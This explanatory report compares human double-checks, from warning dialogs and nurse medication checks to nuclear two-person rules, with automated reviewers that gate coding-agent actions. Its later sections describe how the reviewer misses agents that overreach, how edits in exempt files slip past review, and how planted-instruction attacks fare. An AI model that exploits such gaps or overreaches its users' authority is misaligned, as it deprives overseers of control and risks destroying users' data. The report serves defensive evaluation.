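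To separate habituation from good judgement, an experiment must vary only the number of repetitions. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people answer the same pop-up dialog repeatedly until a line of text inside it changed to an instruction to respond differently. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was a third as large after many repetitions as after few.

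Nobody lost anything by clicking carelessly in that experiment, which might have exaggerated the effect. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) therefore repeated it online with 1,236 participants and added money. Each correct click through a harmless dialog earned a small bonus, and one careless click through a dialog that called for a different answer erased all earnings so far. (All participants received the maximum in the end.) Careless answers became significantly rarer, more so when the bonus per click was larger, but habituation still affected the results. A participant's first loss also made them more attentive, though the effect was small and seemed short-lived. Users of a coding agent may go months without a loss, so experience will seldom renew their attention.

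### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and answered its prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic then had auto mode's automatic reviewer judge the same commands.

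The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%).

People also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Turan assumed this kind of fatigue, but the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and still catches 20% when exhausted, which is more than the testers caught at their freshest. Fatigue therefore accounts for only a small part of the misses. These figures suggest that even if an organisation kept every session below 50 prompts, people would still miss about five in six dangerous commands.

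The drop from 17% to 5% may also have a second cause. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the swap was random. If it came after a set time, for instance, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this experiment, which makes the catch rate hard to interpret. The nearest comparison is with Claude Code's ordinary users, who refuse about 3% of all prompts. Late in a session, testers refused a clearly dangerous command hardly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts in general. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but it suggests that the content of the prompt had little influence on testers' answers by that point.

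The design could also have made people look worse than they are, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment at a bank's website in which two thirds of the participants who were playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one third of those who used their own passwords. If real stakes also halved the testers' misses, people would miss 43% of dangerous commands, still about four times the reviewer's rate. Being evaluated could have had the opposite effect, since people who know they are under evaluation usually take more care than they would alone at their desks.

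Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It makes both the agent and the reviewer, and it published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. The experiment tested only commands that were visibly dangerous. A person who knows that a database holds the only copy of something might catch an innocent-looking command that the reviewer would pass, but the experiment included no such cases. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if people read those requests much more carefully than the testers read theirs.

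### What a person adds to the automatic reviewer

Anthropic also reported how often the reviewer and the testers disagreed, so the theory of layered checks can be tested on real data. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other counts in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
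|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. This improvement of 0.6 percentage points would require prompting the person for every action.

The gain was this small for two reasons. The first is that the testers tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. If each tester's case were separate, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The evidence may be weaker than that, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands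 the testers saw, and one deceptive command shown to many testers would produce several shared misses. Still, the most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

The second reason matters more. Even if their errors had been fully independent, the pair would have stopped only 90.5% of dangerous commands, because a check that catches one in seven can't add much to other checks. Making the person's errors more independent would therefore achieve little unless the person also caught more.

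An appeal stage, in which the user can overrule the reviewer's blocks, would do far more damage than the correlation. In Anthropic's data, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer would have stopped, so the system would stop only 137, and the miss rate would rise from 11% to 87%. Users would see far fewer prompts, and they would presumably take more care if the prompt told them that a reviewer had just blocked the action. Nobody in this experiment saw such a prompt, so we don't know how much more careful they would be. They would have to be much more careful, since each careless approval would undo a correct block.

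### Showing the reviewer more

A person can recognize and refuse a dangerous action only if the screen shows a reason to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an ordinary prompt often shows no such reason. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because the agent put raw invoice rows in the file several steps earlier.

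Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. They do not say how they assigned volunteers to groups, so any difference in results between screens could be partly due to differences between the volunteers. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six proper and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also quoted the user's original instruction and listed every earlier step in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence. In the invoice case, it displayed a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The statement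 was not worded as a violation, and the reviewer could open the recorded steps it was based on.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

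Misses fell by more than half from the first screen to the last, while false blocks rose by about six percentage points. People had become better at telling unsafe requests from proper ones. The share of proper requests they approved exceeded the share of unsafe ones by 37 points with the short description and by 62 with the last screen. This gap would be zero for someone who answered without regard to the content. A screen that merely made people nervous would have raised refusals of both kinds about equally, leaving the gap roughly unchanged.

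Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The effect of organising them is much less certain, because only the comparison between the last two screens isolates it. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. (Given the data and the model, the true value lies in that range with 95% probability.) The organised screen saved about five seconds per decision, but it did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

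Even with the plainest screen, the volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. This is probably partly because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. They were also there to review requests, made only twelve decisions each, and took 16 seconds on a typical one. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

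The richer screen also has greater drawbacks than the table suggests when wrong actions are rare. If the same rates held for an agent with ten wrong actions in 10,000, the richer screen would stop about three more of them than the first screen, but it would also block about 580 more proper actions and take the reviewer about 47 more hours. The case for it is much stronger if the system shows it only before irreversible actions. At the 0.8% share that Anthropic estimated, about 80 of the 10,000 actions would be irreversible, and reading the screens for them would take 45 minutes.

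One weakness of the organised screen is that people must trust its statement of the consequence. All the statements in the experiment were correct, but in a separate test the program that produces them identified 107 of 120 violations, so in real use some screens would leave out the connection that the reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to find out whether people notice.

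### Asking twice, waiting and typing

The simplest safeguard is to ask again without changing the content. The best evidence on this comes from *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014), which describes an experiment with 130,754 certificate warnings in Chrome. Chrome assigned each participating copy of the browser to one of seven versions of the warning. To proceed past three of these, which were modelled on Firefox's warning, people had to click "I Understand the Risks" and then click a second button that appeared. Of the people who made the first click, 98% also made the second.

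The remaining 2% may include people who had clicked by mistake, the error a repeated question is best suited to catch. The second click changed almost nothing for people who had meant the first. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when a warning appears, and that further clicks only carry out that decision.

Changing the warning itself had a larger effect. People clicked through 68% of Chrome's usual warnings and 56% of the warnings modelled on Firefox's. Removing a picture of a watching figure made no difference, nor did changing the colours and style. By elimination, Felt and colleagues attributed the improvement to the wording, the layout or the choice of default button, but did not test these separately.

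The real Firefox had a further step, a dialog that listed what was wrong with the certificate. About 15% of people turned back at this dialog, compared with 2% at a second click that added no information. Akhawe and Felt found that people confirmed at similar rates, mostly between 80% and 88%, whatever problem the dialog listed, so many of those who turned back may have reacted to one more technical-looking obstacle rather than to what it said.

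Forced delays and typed confirmations are stronger obstacles, and the 2013 experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested both. Participants believed they were reviewing online games. One game site, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a system dialog asking to install software. The dialog named the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In a second experiment, the game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer.

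Some dialogs moved a yellow highlight towards the important line. Others combined the highlight with a button that stayed locked for five or ten seconds, or unlocked the button only after the user had typed out the important line. The table gives the share of participants who said yes.

| Dialog | Fake publisher | Real publisher | All files | One cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
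| Highlight only | 43% | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| Highlight and 5-second lock | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and 10-second lock | not tested | not tested | 19% | 24% |
| Typing the important line | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake software almost as often as the real software. The highlight alone opened a gap of 27 points between the two rates. Adding a five-second lock lowered both rates by about ten points and left the gap unchanged. Similarly, in the permission experiment, doubling the lock from five to ten seconds reduced the number of people who granted access to all their files, but it put off as many who were asked only for a cookie. A delay of a few seconds thus seems to make people more reluctant in general, without making them better at spotting the dangerous case. In the permission experiment, about 80 people saw each version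 of the plain dialog, but the groups with a lock or typing had only 28 to 37 people each, so their figures are rough.

Typing separated the two cases better, but it was the slowest method and it discouraged most people from granting even the harmless permission. It also showed that some people will read the information and proceed anyway, which no dialog can prevent. Of the 31 people who typed the fake publisher's name and installed the software, 23 could pick the name from a list afterwards, so they had read it. In pilot tests, people who read the name and still installed the software often said their antivirus program would protect them.

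Delays look more useful once people have stopped reading. In a third experiment, participants clicked "yes" on a stream of identical dialogs for two and a half minutes, then a line in the dialog told them they could finish early by pressing "no". Only 14% of those with a plain dialog responded the first time the line appeared. The rate was 15% with black-and-yellow warning colours, which had worked fairly well on people seeing them for the first time, 59% with the highlight and locked button, and about 73% with typing. Tedious dialogs also gave people more reason to look for a way out, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures may overstate the benefit of the slower methods.

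The 2014 experiment then varied the amount of repetition. The two methods that made people interact with the changing text, by typing it or moving the mouse across it, lost none of their effect as repetition increased. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues could test this only over one short session, so these experiments don't show whether typing stays effective after a year of daily use.

Repeating a question does little more than let people take back a slip. A forced pause can break the habit of clicking, but whether the decision improves depends on what information people then find. When the agent asks to delete old branches, a second "Are you sure?" would probably change few answers. A prompt that states how many branches the agent will delete from the shared server, names the colleagues who still use them and makes the user type the server's name is more likely to work, provided that it appears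 rarely.

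## Trials and field studies of a second person checking

If asking the same person twice achieves little, an organisation can have a second person check the action. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Nobody can take back an injected drug, although an antidote may limit the harm, so the check has to catch errors before the injection. Medicine offers better measurements of a two-person rule than any other field because researchers can plant errors in a simulation, or compare the dose a patient received with the dose the doctor ordered.

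### Two nurses against one

The most informative trial is a randomised simulation from 2026 by Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, and colleagues. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) uses the trial as part of its evidence that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs over 41 sessions of about two hours. In random order, they gave some sets of medicines with one nurse checking alone and others with two nurses separately checking details such as the drug and the dose. The sets contained planted errors, which gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

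Nurses checking alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently detected 77.7%. After adjustment for other factors, the detection rate was 11% higher with two nurses (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%). The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

By the chain formula, two independent checkers who each miss 33.7% of errors should together miss 0.337², or 11.4%, and catch 88.6%. The second nurse should therefore have cut the misses by two thirds, but cut them by only one third. By the same calculation, the shortfall differed between newer and more experienced nurses.

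| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Predicted for two independent nurses | Caught by two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Double checks by experienced nurses came within four points of the prediction. Newer nurses caught no more errors with a partner than alone. They may have caught fewer, but the six-point difference could be chance. The comparison is rough if some pairs mixed the two groups. In a smaller simulation at a British children's hospital, 21 nurses caught 64% of planted problems alone and 88% in pairs, almost exactly the rate expected if the two nurses in a pair miss problems independently. A second checker can therefore help as much as predicted, but an organisation can't count on it.

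Social loafing explains part of the shortfall. Westbrook reports that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone, although the pair together still caught more errors than one nurse did. Loafing was stronger among newer nurses, who detected 26% more errors alone than as the first of two checkers.

A 10% drop would lower a nurse's detection rate from 66.3% to about 60%. If both nurses' rates fell that much and their misses remained independent, the pair would still catch 84% of errors. Loafing would then account for about five of the eleven missing percentage points. The other six probably arise because some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so those the first nurse misses are likely to be harder than average for the second too.

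### Errors that a second person also misses

*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), distinguishes one person's slips from errors caused by the surroundings. A second person will rarely repeat a slip such as a miscalculated dose. But a badly designed label can mislead both nurses, so even an independent check often fails to catch the error. The earlier calculations covered this kind of correlated failure.

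How hard the error is to detect also matters. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient a drug under either a single-check or a double-check rule. All of the double-check group noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group. For a wrong dose, which the nurses could have detected by working it out again, the rates were only 33% and 9%.

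If two nurses checked independently, each catching errors at the single-check rate, pairs would catch 79% of the vial errors and 17% of the dose errors. Both double-check rates were higher, so something besides the second nurse probably helped. The double-check group gave insulin, while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, point out that nurses may take more care with insulin whether or not a double check is required. The dose result also rests on only seven pairs and two single nurses who caught the error, too few to rule out chance.

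What the second person looks for may matter more than having one. ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which nurses doing a second check used a checklist to catch medicines meant for another patient. They caught 15% when the checklist did not mention the patient's identifying details and 80% when it included an instruction to verify them. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that people refuse more unsafe requests when the screen shows the relevant facts.

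A more direct remedy for loafing is to tell people they will get feedback on their own performance. In two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system alone or with a partner while also doing other tasks. Those who shared the job and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, each worked about as well as someone working alone, and the team did better than one person. A log of who approved an action provides such feedback only if somebody later finds out which approvals were wrong and tells the people who gave them.

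### Independent in the policy, primed on the ward

Westbrook's team had already observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on the wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the steps for doing it.

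The nurses did an independent double check for 36 of those doses, or 1.0%. For 92.5%, the check was primed, meaning that one nurse told the other at least one of the details to be checked. For the remaining 6.5%, the nurses did only part of the check or none of it. Compliance with the two-person rule was therefore very high when measured by signatures, even though the second nurse almost never made an independent judgement.

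Mandatory checks had no significant association with errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. The rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from late doses. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. The study is good evidence that primed checks do not prevent most errors, but it cannot exclude a moderate benefit. Its 36 cases of independent checks are too few to show what such checks achieve.

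Results were better where the second check was optional. Nurses asked for one in 416 of 1,577 such cases, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they asked. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which suggests that they used the second check when they were unsure. A colleague who gets a real question may well look harder than one who hears the same request at every dose. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking. The researchers adjusted for this, though those moments may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded.

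*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital organisations. Of these, 63% required the second check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do a double check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer contrasted asking "can you check this morphine?", which gives the checker the answer, with asking "what is this?"

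A permission prompt is like the first question because it shows the user the command the agent has chosen. In an independent check, the user would name the server and the branches before seeing the command, and a program would compare the user's answer with the command. This would be too slow for routine steps but might be tolerable for the few irreversible ones.

The best direct comparison of independent and collaborative checking comes from outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both groups were better at matching information than at analysing and combining it, much as the nurses were better at catching the wrong vial than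 the wrong dose.

Even an independent check will miss an error in a step it leaves out. In simulated emergencies with children, *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that the double check could still have caught but that reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and accepted it. In the others, they apparently never checked that step. The nurses most often left out the route and method of giving the drug, such as whether to give it all at once or as a slow infusion.

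Independent checks also take time that ward staff rarely have. In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting time spent finding a colleague. Nurses in the 2026 simulation overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Software can withhold the first answer from a reviewer every time with almost no extra work.

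### What happened when a hospital dropped the rule

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a test of single checks in a Michigan children's intensive care unit where computers had enforced double checks. When a nurse scanned a medicine on the high-risk list, the computer locked until a second nurse signed off. Finding that nurse took 2 to 32 minutes, and 7.5 on average. The hospital had run at least four projects to get staff to follow the rule better, but error rates did not change appreciably.

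The unit then let nurses check most of these medicines alone and ask a colleague when they had doubts. In the first year, the error rate for the listed medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%, and the team concluded that single checks were safer. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) summarises a longer evaluation, which did not confirm this. Across 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months, reported errors, deaths and length of stay did not differ significantly between the two policies. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, compared with 1.94 minutes for a single check.

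Konwinski and colleagues counted errors that staff reported, which weakens the comparison because removing the second nurse may also remove some of the reports that nurse would have made. The unit also changed its policy at a single point in time instead of assigning it at random. The pilot left out chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, so it supports dropping a universal rule more than it supports abandoning second checks for the most dangerous drugs.

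The unit's technology may also explain the result. Patient Safety Solutions suspects computers were already calculating the doses and barcode scanners comparing medicines with orders, so the second nurse repeated an automatic check. Agent systems have the same arrangement when a person checks after an automatic reviewer, and in Anthropic's experiment the person also added almost nothing.

A scanner, however, can only compare a medicine with the order, so it misses errors in the order itself. A person can catch these by asking whether the order makes sense. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The computer confirmed the drug, dose and patient. The nurse began to doubt the dose only after giving the injection, then tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose.

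### Whether weak evidence is a reason to stop

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and rated only three as good quality. One found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double checks reduce errors. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

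The largest trial in the review, from 1992, did find a benefit. Nurses on three geriatric wards gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. One ward changed from double to single checks partway through, another changed from single to double, and the third double-checked throughout. The recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. Koyama and colleagues doubt the result because errors became rarer on all three wards during the study and staff had to report some kinds of error themselves.

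Even if the whole difference is real, nurses had to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. Double-checking took an estimated 17 extra hours per 1,000 doses on one geriatric ward, and at that rate preventing one error takes about 20 hours of nursing time. Koyama and colleagues estimate that about 1% to 4% of errors cause harm. If the prevented errors were typical, preventing one harmful error would take between 500 and 2,000 hours. That much time is hard to justify for creams and tablets, but easier to justify for a drug that can kill at ten times the intended dose.

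In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019), ISMP accepts that most of the reviewed studies were weak but denies that weak evidence is a reason to abandon selective checks. Most of the studies did not distinguish independent checks from primed ones, and few tested checks reserved for the most dangerous medicines, the only use that ISMP recommends. ISMP also says that all seven studies that compared error rates favoured double checks.

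That last claim is too generous. In one of the seven, which covered 12 rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 under single checks. Another recorded four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found nine studies from other fields, including aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none showed that two people detected more errors than one.

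ISMP is right, though, that the failure of primed checks on thousands of routine doses is weak evidence about independent checks on a few dangerous ones. Both sides want fewer checks and differ mainly on who should choose the cases. ISMP wants each hospital to select them by analysing its risks, while Westbrook would leave the choice to the nurse. The Sydney results for voluntary checks favour Westbrook, but a nurse who is confidently wrong will not ask for help. Nor will a coding agent that has confidently misread "clean up old branches", so a fixed list of actions that always need a second check remains useful even where the agent can ask for one.

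A large trial on working wards would help settle the matter. Halligan (2025) describes an English programme that will design a safe form of single-checking, test whether hospitals can adopt it, and then compare it with double-checking in a trial that introduces the change to some groups before others.

### Two keys for a nuclear weapon

A second person may also deter theft, a benefit that the detection rates above don't measure. All 82 English policies require double checks for controlled drugs, such as opioids, and hospitals use these checks partly to stop staff from diverting the drugs. A second nurse who misses a wrong dose may still deter theft, because a thief would need an accomplice.

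The two-person rule for nuclear weapons mainly serves this second purpose. American forces do not let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon. In the launch centre of a Minuteman missile squadron, two officers verify the codes in a launch order and turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate both sets. A prompt launch also requires a matching command from a second launch centre.

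If one officer in 10,000 were willing to launch without an order, about one random pair in 100 million would consist of two such officers. That protection fails if one officer can persuade or force the other, which is why the rule requires more than a second signature.

The two officers who carry out a nuclear launch order confirm that it is genuine, but they aren't asked to judge whether it is wise. The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and later discharged him. The two-person rule prevents an officer from launching alone, but the president still makes the decision alone. Requiring two administrators to approve the deletion of a database has the same limitation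 if they only confirm that the instruction came from the right manager. They can stop a rogue colleague or a hijacked agent, but they will carry out that manager's mistake.

No public trial has measured how well the two-person rule for nuclear weapons works, and it is hard to see how one could. Nobody would let some crews work alone with live weapons as a comparison group, and an exercise cannot reproduce an officer who really intends an unauthorised launch. The historical record is also inconclusive. Sixty years without such a launch would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 5%, and electronic locks and personnel screening also helped prevent one. The case for the rule rests on reasoning about insiders and on the size of the possible loss.

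### Two people to confirm an AI system's match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies a two-person rule to remote biometric identification by AI systems, such as comparing faces on a camera with a database to find out who people are. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face check that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

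Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer be valid.

Separate verification is weaker than what this report calls an independent check. Even if the two people don't see each other's answers, both can see the match the system proposed, which primes them both. The Act's preamble also allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic record of the two verifications can be enough.

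An experiment with a robot suggests how much this kind of priming may reduce the number of defects a second checker finds. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, after which the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students checking after the robot found 3.3.

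The second group had uncovered almost the whole surface of each board, taken their time, and rated their effort as high. The researchers concluded that these students had probably paid less attention, which a record of their movements would not reveal. On these figures, two people checking after the robot would find 88% of its misses if their errors were independent, barely more than the 84% that one person found without the robot's marks. False face matches may be easier or harder to spot than scratches on a circuit board, but a log showing that two people opened an image and pressed "confirm" would not prove that either had examined it closely.

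## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

An AI model can replace the second person. Anthropic's automatic reviewer did this in the experiment with paid testers and caught 89% of the dangerous commands. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started with that reviewer on. The protection it gives depends on which parts of an action it can see and whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

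### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read files and search text without review because these steps change nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, since users can inspect those edits in the project's version history. The user's own allow rules still apply, except those broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Many users have saved such a rule, for example one that permits any command starting with "python". Auto mode sets these rules aside because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

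The reviewer checks the remaining actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides whether the action runs. When an action is refused, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

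An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally appear, so anything the first agent asks for looks as if the user had authorised it. The reviewer therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's own words.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they cannot sway the decision. It also removes tool outputs, such as the text of web pages, because attackers plant instructions there. A separate program scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

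Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When the explanations and tool results were included, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest overreaching ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it did not have their requests.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published its first test results in March 2026. It measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. A third test set contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

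| | Proper actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can overturn the filter's blocks but can't add new ones. It clears about 95% of the proper actions that the filter stopped, but also about one in nine of the overreaching ones. For an agent with ten wrong actions in 10,000, this means about 810 fewer false blocks and one more miss. That trade-off is worthwhile for routine commands, but not for a command that could destroy the only copy of a year's records. For irreversible actions, an organisation could let the filter's block stand or refer the case to a person. If 80 of the 10,000 actions were irreversible, the filter would wrongly block about seven of them at its usual rate, and at most 80.

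With nine misses in only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger in a deletion or in overwriting the shared record of changes, but wrongly accepted something the user had said as permission. For example, the user might have written "clean up the PR" (pull request), which does not authorise the agent to overwrite that record. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated this as standing consent. Anthropic reworded the reviewer's instructions to correct the error but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

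The request to clean up old branches shows why this is hard to fix. Studying the command more closely cannot settle whether the user also meant the branches on the shared server, but asking the user can.

### Unclear requests and deliberate attacks

Ji, Li and colleagues tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), the first independent study of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but not the target, scope or risk of the action. They examined the 253 actions in which the agent changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the user's authority.

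The exemption for file edits contributed to the 81% miss rate. The reviewer never saw 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits inside the project folder, and an agent can often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues chose unclear requests on purpose. The difference suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely users say what they want.

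The reviewer has done better against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a project is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

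Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, however, because the models themselves ignored nearly all the planted instructions. Even without a reviewer, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access to the computer and 5.8% of the time in the mode with an automatic reviewer. The reviewer and the restrictions that come with it stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published these figures. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, welcomed the result for Claude but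 asked for more independent confirmation.

### What the text of a command hides

A reviewer that reads only an agent's commands can miss harm done by the programs those commands start. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a project's own clean-up routine before rebuilding the software. The same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

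Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. They ran the tasks in Claude Code's auto mode but used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the results reflect the design more than Anthropic's product. The agent did damage in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

They then replaced it with a review procedure that runs each command in an isolated environment, gives the reviewer a report of what changed, and keeps the changes only if the reviewer approves. Damage fell to 6.9% with the same agent and reviewing model.

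Stricter review of the text would not have achieved this. In further runs outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues varied what the reviewing model received.

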